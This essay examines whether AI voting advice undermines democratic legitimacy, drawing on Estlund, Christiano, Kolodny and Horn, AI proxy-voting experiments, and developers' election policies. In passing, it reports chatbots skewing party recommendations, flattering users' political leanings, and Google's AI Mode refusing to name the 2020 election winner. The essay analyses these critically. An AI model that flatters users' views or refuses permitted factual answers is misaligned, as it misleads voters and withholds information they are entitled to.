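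A shift in average opinion, like the one Luettgau and colleagues found, does not by itself show that opinions have become less diverse. If everyone moves three points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, their opinions are as far apart as before. Similar answers from different models do not show that users think alike either, because users ask different questions and reject some of what they read. Adam Johnson, for example, spent hours bringing his own concerns into the conversation.

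The risk is probably greatest on subjects that voters have never thought about. Most of Fisher and colleagues' participants started by asking what the topic was, and someone who does that gets her first view of the problem from the assistant. If most voters did the same with an obscure ballot measure to create a new agency, they might all consider its cost and never ask who would run the agency.

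But an assistant can also bring in ideas that a voter's own circle lacks. If a group of friends all think like the engineer, an assistant that thinks like the builder would raise them from an average of 75 to 100, even though it is less able than any of them. Similarly, a homeowner whose friends all own their homes could learn from Claude how a housing measure would affect renters, and a renter could learn what worries homeowners. The two circles would then have more in common, but each would have a wider range of ideas to discuss without having to give up its own.

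Whether this happens depends partly on what people ask. A voter who asks "Which candidate fits my values?" is likely to get a narrower answer than one who asks "What would someone who disagrees with me say?" It also depends on how much assistants adapt to their users. An assistant that leans towards the user's party, as ChatGPT did slightly with its memory on, is less likely to bring in the other side's concerns. Assistants also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. If the builder remembers where the river broke through last time, but trusts the assistant's plan and stays quiet at the town meeting, the engineer won't learn where it happened.

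## Legitimacy that does not depend on right answers: equal say and self-government

Even if AI advice makes majorities less reliable, the 4,800 people who voted against the flood wall may still have to pay for it. Whether they do depends on whether premise 5 is true, that a loss of reliability is a loss of legitimacy. Philosophers who think legitimacy comes from equality or self-government reject this premise. Others think reliability matters, but that a democracy needs very little of it.

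### How reliable does a democracy have to be?

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks why a society that cared only about fairness would hold elections. It could toss a coin instead, which is cheaper and treats everyone equally, since no one can influence the result. But hardly anyone would feel obliged to pay for a flood wall because a coin toss had favored building it. Estlund concludes that we count people's opinions partly because we expect them to lead to better decisions than a coin toss would.

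But Estlund doesn't think a decision has to be right to be binding. He compares laws to jury verdicts. If a jury convicts an innocent woman after a proper trial, the jailer may not release her just because he disagrees, and if it acquits a guilty man, his neighbours may not punish him themselves. Nobody would owe verdicts this respect if juries reached them at random. Estlund thinks laws are also binding because they come from a procedure that tends to get things right, even when a particular law is a mistake. Someone whose taxes are unjustly high, though not ruinous, still has to pay them if a properly working democracy set the rate. He calls this view epistemic proceduralism. It has limits. For example, no majority could make it legitimate to boil criminals in oil.

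Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains how such a procedure can bind people who never agreed to it. He imagines a place without courts, where a group devises a system of jury trials that works reasonably well. He argues that it would be wrong to refuse the system's authority, and that people can't escape an obligation by wrongly refusing it. He makes the same argument about democracy. A loss of reliability would therefore matter if it were so large that refusing democracy's authority was no longer wrong.

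To have this authority, a democracy must do better than a random choice among the options, and not much worse than any undemocratic system would. It must also be possible to show this in terms that every "qualified" point of view can accept. A point of view can be qualified without being true, but some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, are not qualified. Because of this requirement, Estlund doesn't give power to experts. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but reasonable people disagree about who they are.

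Estlund doesn't rest this claim on the jury theorem because he isn't sure that individual voters do better than chance. People with systematic prejudices can easily do worse. What counts as chance also depends on how officials word the ballot. Suppose a county could build a small water plant, a large one, one in ten years, or none. A random choice among the four is right a quarter of the time. If officials merge the first three options and the ballot asks only "plant or no plant?", a random choice is right half the time, even though voters are no more competent.

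He relies on discussion instead. In the old story, several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant. If they voted on whether it was an elephant, each would probably say no, so the majority would be wrong. They might well work out what it was by telling one another what they had felt.

### How much reliability can Estlund's view afford to lose?

In an earlier example, a large electorate was right on 80 of 100 two-way questions. When many voters followed an adviser who was right 70 percent of the time, the electorate was right on only 70, though this was still more than the 50 expected from tossing coins. On Estlund's view, the laws passed when voters followed the adviser could be just as binding as those passed before, because he doesn't think every drop in accuracy reduces authority.

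He also says that the procedure should be the best, or close to the best, of those that all qualified points of view could accept, which makes his view stricter. If some limit on AI advice would bring the electorate back to 80, and nobody could reasonably object to the limit, a critic could argue that a democracy without it falls short of this standard.

Estlund also counts some mistakes as much worse than others, giving special weight to avoiding six disasters: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He assigns no exact weights, but suppose that ten of the hundred questions concern such disasters and count ten times as much as the rest. The highest possible score is then 190, and coin tosses would earn 95 on average. An electorate that gets 81 of the 90 ordinary questions right, but only one of the ten about disasters, scores 91, which is worse than chance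 even though it answers 82 percent of the questions correctly. An AI assistant might do this much damage by misleading voters about an epidemic, but not by giving them bad advice about school boards.

AI advice may be a greater threat to Estlund's requirement that everyone be able to accept the case for democracy. His case is that citizens who reason together tend to do better than chance. If most of them copied one assistant, the majority would do better than chance only if the assistant did, and some citizens could reasonably doubt that. Estlund takes seriously a similar doubt about John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people rule wisely, but he thinks it reasonable to suspect that educated people also share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their education does good. Citizens could suspect the same of an assistant, even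 one that was in fact right 90 percent of the time.

This objection is stronger than the one about lost reliability because it holds even if the assistant chooses at least as well as the voters. But it applies only if so many people copy the assistant that it decides most results. Judging by surveys of how many voters ask for advice, no national electorate is near that point.

### Equal say

The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny base democracy on equality. In *The Authority of Democracy* (2004), Christiano starts from the fact that people need common rules but disagree about justice, and that everyone's view of it tends to favour their own interests and experience. Giving everyone an equal say lets them all see that their interests are treated as equally important. A resident who refuses to pay for the flood wall because she is sure the majority was wrong sets her own judgement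 above her neighbours'. On Christiano's view, her refusal is wrong for that reason, and it would be just as wrong if the wall turned out to be useless.

Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), is concerned with social hierarchy. Governments have enormous power over everyone they govern. If some citizens had more opportunity than others to influence how the government uses this power, the others would be their inferiors. Lazar and Manuali draw on Kolodny to explain how citizens can remain equals when only a few hold office. They remain equals because the officeholders' power is subject to a procedure in which everyone has an equal right to take part.

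Premise 5 is false on both views, because a vote in which everyone has an equal say can be binding no matter how often such votes reach the wrong answer. Estlund would object that a coin toss also treats everyone equally. An egalitarian can reply that people want a say, which a coin toss doesn't give them.

### Does a company that advises millions have too much power?

AI advice can also make citizens' say unequal, a problem touched on earlier in van Wietmarschen's argument. An adviser with thousands of followers has far more say than an ordinary citizen, even if the advice is good. If 0.8 percent of voters follow an assistant's recommendation, as roughly estimated earlier, that is 8,000 people in an electorate of a million. An executive who could change the recommendation could move thousands of votes besides her own.

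One reply is that influence has always been unequal. A popular bishop or talk-show host can move thousands of votes, and few people think this makes an election illegitimate as long as listeners are free to ignore them. Kolodny asks for equal opportunity to influence decisions, and some people will always make more of their opportunities than others. But running an assistant with a billion users takes vast amounts of money, so almost nobody has the opportunity to do it. Estlund also objects to influence that comes from wealth, though mainly because it distorts public discussion and so leads to worse decisions.

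It also matters whether anyone controls a model's influence on voters. Miyazaki and Hall suspected that models recommended the Japanese Communist Party because its website and newspaper were free to read. If so, nobody at the companies chose this, and it is hard to say whom the voters were subordinate to. But once executives know about the lean and can decide whether to correct it, they have a kind of power over the election even if they do nothing, much as a king who leaves his subjects alone is still a king. A philosopher who thinks power is objectionable only when someone uses it would not object to this.

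### Parties, unions and newspapers

Other organisations also tell large numbers of people how to vote. The table compares them with AI assistants on four points.

| Adviser | Is it open about its aims? | Do rivals answer it? | To whom does it answer? | Can outsiders inspect what it said? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Yes, it openly wants to win | Yes, constantly | Voters and its own members | Manifestos and broadcasts, but not talks on the doorstep |
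| Union | Yes, it speaks for its members | Often, especially employers | Members, who elect its leaders | Endorsements, but often not meetings |
| Newspaper | Partly, through its editorials | Yes, if the town has another paper | Its owner, its readers and the courts | Yes, everyone can read the same copy |
| AI assistant | Seldom, as it usually presents itself as neutral | Rarely, because rivals don't see the conversation | The company's owners, customers and regulators | Only by testing it, unless users or the company share conversations |

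Assistants are easier to inspect than the table suggests. Researchers could test a set of chatbots with 36,300 invented voters in a week, which they could never do with party canvassers. But these tests only show what an assistant tells invented voters. Real users may have told it about themselves for months, and it may answer them differently. Those differences would be harder to notice than a newspaper telling Democrats one thing and Republicans another, because the newspaper would have to print two editions.

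All four are less accountable than they look. Losing one subscriber hardly affects a newspaper, and losing one ChatGPT user hardly affects OpenAI. Voters can at least remove a party from office if enough of them agree. People who never use an AI assistant still live under the governments it helps to elect, and they have no comparable way to remove the company that runs it, though they can press for regulation.

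The table leaves out what may be the most important difference for an egalitarian, which is that parties and unions let people with little influence combine it. When a nurses' union endorses a candidate, much of its influence is the combined influence of thousands of nurses, who can replace the leaders who speak for them. The users of an AI assistant have not joined anything, and the assistant's influence over them belongs to the company.

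Newspapers are therefore the closest precedent, and critics have long complained about rich owners who use their papers to choose governments. The precedent doesn't show that this kind of influence is harmless. An AI assistant could even be better than a town's only newspaper if the assistant's owner wanted no particular election result and let outsiders check this.

### Votes as expressions of what people want

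Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, thinks that epistemic democrats misunderstand what a vote is. Voters use a ballot to state whom they prefer, not to judge which candidate would do most for the district's well-being over the next four years, and their reasons may be unrelated to the public good. Jurors, by contrast, answer questions of fact. For Horn, the point of counting votes equally is to let a group ask for what it wants and get it.

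He still calls a person's vote "correct" if she understands the voting rule and her vote reflects her attitude to the options at the time. An election result is correct if the procedure was fair and the count accurate. If most of the town wants the flood wall, the vote to build it is correct in this sense even if the wall is never needed.

On this view, it matters little whether voters judge independently. If 5,200 people want the wall because they all read the same summary, they still want it, and the vote still counts them. Horn also asks what epistemic democrats would do if the jury theorem turned out to be useless. He argues that they would have no reason to keep democracy if it were valuable only for finding right answers. He doubts that people mourn a collapsing democracy because they have lost a source of accurate judgements.

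Horn's opponents have two main objections. Landemore asks why politicians would campaign with arguments if no option were truly better than another. Horn replies that reasons can change what people want, for instance by helping them see what they would enjoy about a result. The second objection rests on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Critics infer that a group has no coherent will to discover. Horn answers that a group needs only a sensible rule for the choice in front of it. Eight friends buying soda for a party could choose a flavour by several methods, each of them democratic.

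Horn is right that many votes report a preference, but preferences often depend on beliefs that can be false. Residents who want the wall because they think it will stop floods would no longer want it if they learned that it wouldn't. When Estlund asks his students how people vote, most say that others vote selfishly but that they themselves vote for the common good. Someone who votes for the common good may want a result very much and still be wrong that it serves the common good.

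If votes express what people want, the main concern is advice that misstates what they want. In the Dutch test, chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched that party's perfectly. A voter who followed such advice would have supported a party that suited her less. Strictly speaking, Horn's definition might still count her vote as correct, because by election day she preferred the party she chose. To explain what went wrong, we have to distinguish between what she wanted the government to do and which party the advice led her to think would do it.

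Correlated errors matter here too. Voters' wishes can be alike without harm, but if the errors in reporting those wishes are one-sided, as the chatbots' errors about Tisza supporters were in the Hungarian test, the wrong side can win.

Horn's view gives weaker grounds for objecting to an assistant that changes what people want. If hours of conversation had made Adam Johnson a committed Democrat, a vote for the Democrat would have been correct on this view, because it would have reflected his attitude at the time. Horn quotes the philosopher Everett Hall, who held that whatever a person "freely" chooses is good. The word "freely" leaves open whether a choice made with an assistant's help is the voter's own.

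### When is a vote the voter's own?

Rousseau thought citizens of a good democracy could obey the law and still obey only themselves. Estlund thinks no theory can show how, because someone who must obey a law she voted against isn't ruling herself. AI advice can't deprive her of individual self-rule if she never had it. A people can still govern itself collectively even though some of its members lose each vote, but it is doubtful that it does if its members cast votes that aren't really theirs.

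A voter can leave most of the reasoning behind her vote to someone else without making the vote any less her own. Mia Taylor wanted to keep Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude worked out which candidate was most likely to stop him. If she followed the advice, her vote served an aim she already had. A reasonable test is whether a voter can say what her vote is for and would stand by it if she learned how the assistant had arrived at its advice. Taylor would probably pass this test, but a voter might fail it if she discovered that her assistant had chosen a party because its website was free to read.

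The test is harder to pass when the advice is moral. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim on it, and you know that 999 of the claims are true. You draw one that reads "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible." The claim is almost certainly true, but the card doesn't include a reason. Estlund thinks you might sensibly decline to adopt it as your own judgement, although he admits that this is puzzling, since nobody would treat a reliable physicist that way. Similarly, a voter who copies an assistant's verdict on the abortion measure can't say what makes it right, even if it is, so it is hard to call it her view.

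Furlanis and Cerovac, who want citizens and AI to cooperate more closely, distinguish two ways of doing so. In "weak" symbiosis, AI is a useful tool for particular democratic goals, while in "strong" symbiosis, people and AI depend on each other for democracy to survive. A voter who uses Gemini as a research tool can stop using it and still take part. If citizens could no longer form political opinions without an assistant, each of their votes might still pass the test, but they couldn't govern themselves without a system that few of them controlled.

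The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI. Most were young and urban, so the results don't represent any country's population. About half wanted an AI that helped them understand community issues while they made the decision, and only 3.7 percent wanted one that decided on their behalf. Sixty-six percent said that AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. A poll can't settle what makes a decision legitimate, but this answer shows that many people care about something besides accuracy.

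### An AI that votes in a person's place

AI leaves voters the least to do when it casts their votes for them. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how well this would work in *Generative AI voting*. They gave six language models descriptions of real voters, including age, education and political interests, had the models vote as those people would, and compared the models' choices with the voters' own. The votes came from the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and from a 2023 scheme in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose local projects to fund.

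In the US elections, the models matched individual voters 84.5 percent of the time. If the models had cast these people's votes in a two-candidate race, about 15 in every hundred would have had their vote go to the candidate they opposed. The matches tended to be closer for left-leaning voters and poorer for white voters, so some groups would have been represented more accurately than others, even though each person still had one vote.

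In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, the models' agreement with individual voters was only about 6 percent on a measure that compares options in pairs. The models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. People's choices matched their earlier ones 97 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 76 percent for four of the models. Most of the models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

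The models matched real voters much more closely on the winning projects than on individual ballots. Under two voting methods that try to represent voters proportionally, the models' results agreed with the real ones about 70 percent of the time. One of these methods, equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters' parts can cover the cost. Many cheap projects win under this method, and they need few supporters, so the list of winners is hard to change. When 80 percent of voters stayed away, 84 percent of the winning projects still won. The AI's good results are therefore partly due to the voting method.

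Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could make up for low turnout. They removed the ballots of voters with low digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions, and had AI vote in their place. In one test with 252 voters, 126 had little interest in politics, and models voted for 94 of them. This restored up to 50 percent more of the agreement lost through abstention than having models vote for randomly chosen voters. The researchers could check these results because all the "abstainers" had in fact voted. Real abstainers may want different things, and there are no ballots from them to compare with the AI's votes.

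Majumdar and colleagues don't recommend replacing voters. They intend AI representation for people who want to take part but find it difficult, not for those who abstain on purpose, and they hope it would bring people back to the polls and so become unnecessary. The contrast between the 6 percent and the 70 percent is the most worrying result for self-government, because AI stand-ins could vote quite differently from the people they represented and still give a town most of the projects it would have chosen.

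Lazar and Manuali accept that elected politicians often represent people badly and that an AI might one day do so more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running, but even an AI that represented people faithfully would worry them. They list six values that democracy serves, and only one of them, collective intelligence, depends on finding good answers. The other five are equality, authorisation of those in power, participation, conciliation between opponents, and the chance to change one's mind through contact with others.

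Their simplest objection is that people can't develop civic virtue by handing politics over to a machine. They also point out that a model built from a survey treats a person's opinions as fixed. Even if she were surveyed again from time to time, she would still miss hearing an opponent and coming to see the issue differently. In the flood-wall town, a stand-in for the builder might vote exactly as he would have that morning, but its vote wouldn't reflect what he would have thought after an evening with the engineer.

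Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the losers would have reason to accept the result. When officials count ballots, everyone can understand how the votes led to the outcome, but nobody can inspect how a language model reached its answer. This objection is strongest when the model combines people's views into a decision. If AI stand-ins cast ordinary ballots and officials count them, the count remains open to inspection. The losers could still question whether the absent voters wanted what the model chose for them, which a recount could not settle.

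Finally, Lazar and Manuali question whether democracy would keep its ability to find good answers if language models voted in place of citizens. They ask whether the jury theorem would still apply and whether the models would have the same cognitive diversity. A perfect stand-in would copy a person's mistakes as well as her good choices, leaving the correlation between votes unchanged. But if one model mispredicts thousands of people's votes in the same way, it adds a shared error to what were separate opinions. Stand-ins also couldn't contribute what people usually learn by taking part. Lazar and Manuali note that political opponents bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that new policies often come from people who are active in public life.

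### Which accounts does the argument threaten?

The argument from shared errors most damages the view, which Estlund attributes to Rousseau, that a decision is legitimate only if it is correct. On that view, if AI advice lowers a majority's reliability from 80 percent to 70, the state loses the right to enforce ten more decisions in every hundred. The argument also threatens any view on which legitimacy rises and falls with reliability. Estlund's own view is much less vulnerable. AI advice threatens it only if advised majorities do no better than chance once grave mistakes are given their proper weight, if they do much worse than an alternative that everyone could accept, or if the public case for democracy comes to depend on trusting a disputed adviser.

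The argument does not affect Christiano's, Kolodny's or Horn's accounts, or accounts based on self-government, because none of them bases legitimacy on the accuracy of voters' judgements. Philosophers who hold these views can still object to AI advice, but on other grounds. Suppose one company owns an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time and tells every citizen how to vote. If everyone obeyed it, the majority would be right 99 percent of the time. Someone who cared only about reliability would have little to object to, but for someone who cares about equality or self-government, this would be one of the worst cases.

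## What an AI assistant should say when a voter asks for advice

Mia Taylor sent Claude a photograph of her Los Angeles ballot, which listed dozens of local contests, and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Suppose another voter does the same the night before an election, with a ballot of thirty contests. She knows whom she wants for governor, but she has never heard of either candidate for county judge, knows little about the school board and can't decide about the $300 million water bond.

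An AI assistant will probably give much the same answer to everyone who asks about the same ballot. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Advice that would be harmless from a friend could therefore be a bad policy for an assistant.

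A policy for answering these voters should be judged on whether it spreads errors that many voters then share, whether it leaves the decision with the voter, whether it treats parties and candidates fairly, and whether it helps people who would otherwise guess or leave the contest blank. The first and last tests both affect how often the majority is right, and they often conflict. The other two matter even to people who think legitimacy doesn't depend on whether the majority is right.

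### Five possible answers

An assistant could respond to the photograph in at least five ways:

1. Refuse, and refer the voter to official sources. The assistant tells her that it doesn't recommend candidates and links to the county's election website.
2. Give sourced facts only. For county judge, it lists each candidate's legal experience, endorsements and past rulings, with links.
3. Compare the candidates on criteria the voter sets. It asks what she wants in a judge. If she wants experience with criminal trials, it shows her who has more.
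4. Give the best case for each side. For the water bond, it sets out the strongest arguments for and against.
5. Recommend, with reasons, if asked. It names a candidate for judge and explains why.

| Policy | Does it spread shared errors? | Does the voter decide? | Is it fair to candidates? | Does it help someone who would guess or abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and refer | Only if the links are wrong | Yes | Mostly, though familiar names may benefit | Very little |
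| Sourced facts | Yes, if facts are wrong or missing | Yes | Only if the candidates' records are equally full | Yes, if she has time to read them |
| Voter's criteria | Yes, but some errors cancel out | Mostly, though the assistant applies the criteria | It depends on how the assistant measures each one | Yes, if she knows what she wants |
| Best case for each side | Yes, if an important argument is missing | Yes | Yes for two sides, but not easily for many | More on ballot measures than on candidates |
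| Recommend | Yes, the most | Only if she examines the reasons | Hard to ensure | The most |

### What a refusal costs

Refusing to advise voters leaves them no better informed, but whether this makes the better candidate less likely to win depends on what they do next. Suppose 10,000 people cast ballots in an election that includes a race for county judge. Of these, 4,000 know something about the candidates, and they favour the better one by 2,400 votes to 1,600. The other 6,000 know nothing. If they guess at random, they split about evenly and the better candidate almost certainly wins. She also wins if they all leave the race blank. But if they all follow the same advice from an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, she wins only 90 percent of the time. In this case, refusing gives her a better chance than advice that is usually right.

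But people may not guess at random. Some might pick a familiar surname or the first name on the list. If 60 percent of the 6,000 choose the first name, and the better candidate is listed second, she loses by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If the county draws the order by lot, she wins only about half the time, and copying the assistant would greatly improve her chances. So a refusal protects the majority only if the voters' guesses don't mostly favor the same candidate.

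Voters who leave a contest blank because an assistant refuses to advise them lose their say in it, even if the result doesn't change. Erikson points out that people need some political knowledge to make good use of party platforms and other conventional sources, while a chatbot can start from whatever the user knows. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat featured in The Philadelphia Inquirer, faced 61 candidates for governor. With Claude's help, he narrowed them down to two, asked for advice on strategy and filled in his ballot in under half an hour. He called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done." His confidence doesn't show that he chose well, but a link to the county's website would have done little to help him choose among 61 candidates.

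Refusing to answer can also favor one side. Whatever the reason, treating a settled election result as too sensitive to state helps those who deny it. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine, would not name the winner of the 2020 presidential election, although Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden (Katz, 2026, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*). Journalists who connected through other countries got a direct answer from AI Mode (Molloy, 2026, *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*). Google blamed a technical gap, but Molloy objects that nobody outside the company can check that explanation.

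A defender of refusal can reply that this is only an argument against a badly written rule, since an assistant could decline to choose a judge for the voter and still answer every factual question about the election. That limit is sensible, but adopting it makes the first policy the same as the second.

### Facts, criteria and arguments

The main difficulty with giving only facts is that far more of them are available about some candidates than others. A sitting judge may have twelve years of rulings, while her challenger has only a website with a photograph and a slogan. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for contests that get little news coverage. Erikson reports that when the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots again before the March 2026 municipal elections, the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. She attributes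 this to the chatbots having little information about the local parties.

The assistant should use the same headings for the judge and her challenger, and leave a heading visibly empty when it has found nothing to put there. Shortening the judge's entry to match her challenger's would remove facts the voter needs. The voter may still hold the gaps against the challenger, so the assistant should explain that a gap means it found no information, not that he has no experience.

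Letting the voter set the criteria leaves more of the judgement to her, but the way the assistant measures a criterion can determine which candidate it recommends. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta Republican who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate in his state's primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to rely on voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, who was running for governor. Voting history is a reasonable measure, but it leaves out candidates who have never held office, and Johnson might not have noticed that. An assistant should point out such omissions before it ranks anyone.

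One advantage of this policy is that the errors it causes can cancel out when voters want different things. Suppose the assistant wrongly reports that the sitting judge gives harsher sentences than her challenger would. Voters who want harsh sentences will mistakenly support her, and voters who want lenient ones will mistakenly oppose her. If the two groups are about the same size, their errors largely cancel, even though they come from one source. The errors don't cancel if the false report is about something nearly everyone views the same way, such as whether the judge took a bribe. An assistant should therefore check claims about honesty and competence with particular care.

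Voters who have never thought about what makes a good judge may have no criteria to give the assistant. It can suggest some, such as trial experience, sentencing record and ratings by other lawyers, but many voters will accept the list as given. If the list leaves out how the candidates treat defendants who can't afford a lawyer, few voters will think to ask about it.

Presenting the best case for each side works well for the water bond, where there are only two options and serious arguments for each. A voter who had thought only about the falling aquifer would learn that most of the water may go to housing that hasn't been built yet. This approach is impractical for 61 candidates, and even with two, the assistant may make a better case for a candidate than he has ever made for himself. Two equally polished arguments can also make a question look evenly balanced when most of the evidence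 favors one side, so the assistant also has to tell the voter which factual claims the evidence supports.

### Should an assistant name a candidate?

The case for recommending a candidate is that the voter asked for a recommendation and can't study thirty contests in one evening. If the assistant has just listed five reasons to prefer one judge and none to prefer the other, refusing to say which it would choose may seem evasive. Askell and colleagues criticise vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", although they also allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself.

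Recommending how to vote is also the policy most likely to change a result by mistake. In contests that voters know little about, a recommendation can change the result even if only a small share of them follow it, as the opinion-leader model showed. Giving reasons helps only if voters examine them, and someone with 29 other contests to decide may not.

It matters whether the recommendation depends on the voter's own aims. Taylor had told Claude that she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, so its advice to vote for Karen Bass was a claim about how to do that. The voter with thirty contests has sent only a photograph. The assistant could name a judge for her only by guessing her politics or supplying values she hasn't expressed. Even if it relied on a widely accepted criterion such as experience, it would be assuming that she cares more about that than about how the judge sentences people.

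Advice that follows from a voter's own aim can still be wrong for many people at once. In the Los Angeles primary, the top two candidates advanced to the general election. A voter who wanted to keep Pratt out should have voted for whichever of the other two, Bass or Nithya Raman, was in more danger of finishing behind him. The right advice depended on a forecast, and a wrong forecast could have misdirected every user with the same aim. Bass and Raman both advanced. An assistant that gives strategic advice should state the forecast it relies on and how uncertain that forecast is, so that a voter who has seen a newer poll can disagree.

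### Can an answer be neutral?

Even an assistant that never recommends a candidate steers voters through the facts and sources it chooses and the order it presents them in. Rafael Batista, quoted by NPR, points out that AI companies don't disclose how their models choose sources, which makes the models' biases hard to identify.

Publishing the method doesn't remove the problem, as older voting tools show. Gemenis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and voting advice applications*, reviews research on questionnaires such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. Different sets of questions favour different parties, and different formulas for matching voters to parties are likely to produce different results from the same answers. In Lithuania, populists took positions close to the average voter's to score well.

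A published method lets people object to it. In 2019, a court in Cologne forced Wahl-O-Mat offline after a small party complained that users could compare only eight parties at a time. No party could make a similar complaint about a conversation it had never seen. Assistants can't be perfectly neutral, but their makers can publish the headings under which they compare candidates and the kinds of sources they prefer.

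The assistant can list the candidates in a random order for each user, so that if readers tend to favour whoever comes first, every candidate benefits equally often. Choosing sources is harder, because it has no equivalent of a random order. Citing the local newspaper's endorsement for judge gives the paper more influence, but leaving it out withholds the view of people who have probably interviewed both candidates. The assistant can cite the endorsement as an opinion and say who else has endorsed each candidate.

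Fisher (2025) treats several of these responses as approximations of neutrality, including refusal, presenting both sides, and avoidance, as when an assistant replies only that the election is on Tuesday. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a definition that is easier to measure. People on every side of an issue rate possible answers, and the assistant gives the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. Suppose 90 percent of the water bond's supporters and 30 percent of its opponents approve of one summary, while 70 percent of supporters and 65 percent of opponents approve of another. The second is more neutral by this definition because its lowest approval is 65 percent, compared with 30 percent for the first.

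This definition gives companies a target that doesn't depend on their own idea of the political centre. But the summary with the most approval may not be the most accurate. If the bond's opponents dislike hearing how fast the aquifer is falling, a summary that leaves out the figure may get more approval. The Center for Human-Compatible AI offers its method only as a default when more specific knowledge is lacking, which suggests settling the facts first and using approval to choose the wording and emphasis. In a race for county judge, there may not be any organised sides to ask.

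Developers also disagree about how much space each view should get. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says an assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". For a school board candidate with 2 percent support, OpenAI's rule might produce one line and Anthropic's a full paragraph. OpenAI's rule makes it harder for unknown candidates to become known, while Anthropic's can make a fringe candidate look like a serious contender. Equal space seems fairer in a local race, where low support may only reflect a lack of coverage.

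### Tailoring without flattery

An assistant that adapts its answer to the voter may tell her what she wants to hear. David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases and present candidates' views from the voter's perspective. The assistant might describe the same judge as "compassionate" to our voter if she mentions that she is a Democrat and as "soft on crime" to a Republican.

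Some tailoring is harmless, because people who want different things should get different rankings, but the facts should stay the same. Two neighbours with opposite politics should see the same account of each judge's record, in the same words, even if the assistant ranks a different judge first for each of them. Researchers can test this by giving an assistant the same ballot with opposite political descriptions of the voter.

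Flattery also shows that the tests can conflict. An assistant that repeats each user's own leanings does well on the first test, because it adds no shared error, but it fails the last. It would be perverse to prefer flattery to facts on the strength of the first test, since the voter asked for advice because she didn't know enough.

A voter who has talked to an assistant for months may want it to use what it knows about her values. The assistant can reasonably do so if it first shows her the values it will use and lets her correct them. It should not infer from unrelated information, such as her shopping lists, that she would prefer a lenient judge.

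Overall bias rates are a poor measure of this problem. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code, so the rate among answers about candidates could be much higher.

### What developers' own rules say

No major developer has published a rule for the photographed ballot, but several have published relevant principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda. It says that selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics can be forms of steering, and calls refusal "itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an update on 18 August 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits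 of models' abilities, and mentions no change to the political rules.

Two examples in the *Model Spec* come close to the voter's request. In one, a user asks whether to break up with someone, and the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you". In the other, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and it flips an imaginary coin. A coin toss wouldn't help voters decide, though it also wouldn't lead them into the same error. If 20 percent of voters followed truly random picks and 55 percent of the rest chose the better option, that option would still get 54 percent of the vote.

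OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated on 20 October, promises politically neutral answers and states the goal of helping people "make their own decisions". For registration, deadlines and polling places, ChatGPT uses data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. Anthropic sends Claude's users to the same nonprofit's TurboVote service. An error in the nonprofit's data could reach users of both companies, but sharing a source is probably worth that risk, because each polling place has one correct address and officials know it.

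OpenAI bars political advertisements from ChatGPT, which partly addresses Erikson's worry that sponsored content could get into voting advice. It also prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so a campaign may not use ChatGPT to send 10,000 voters a message in favour of one judge. But if 10,000 voters ask ChatGPT about the race and its answers favour that judge each time, the effect on the result could be similar. These voters asked for advice, and nobody need have intended the result. That matters for whether anyone manipulated them, but their errors would be just as similar to one another.

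OpenAI has also cited scale as a reason for models not to stay silent. Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* quotes an earlier *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI told models not to avoid topics in ways that "if repeated at scale" could shut some viewpoints out of public life. A librarian who won't discuss a small party has little effect on it, but an assistant with a billion users that did the same could make the party much harder to find.

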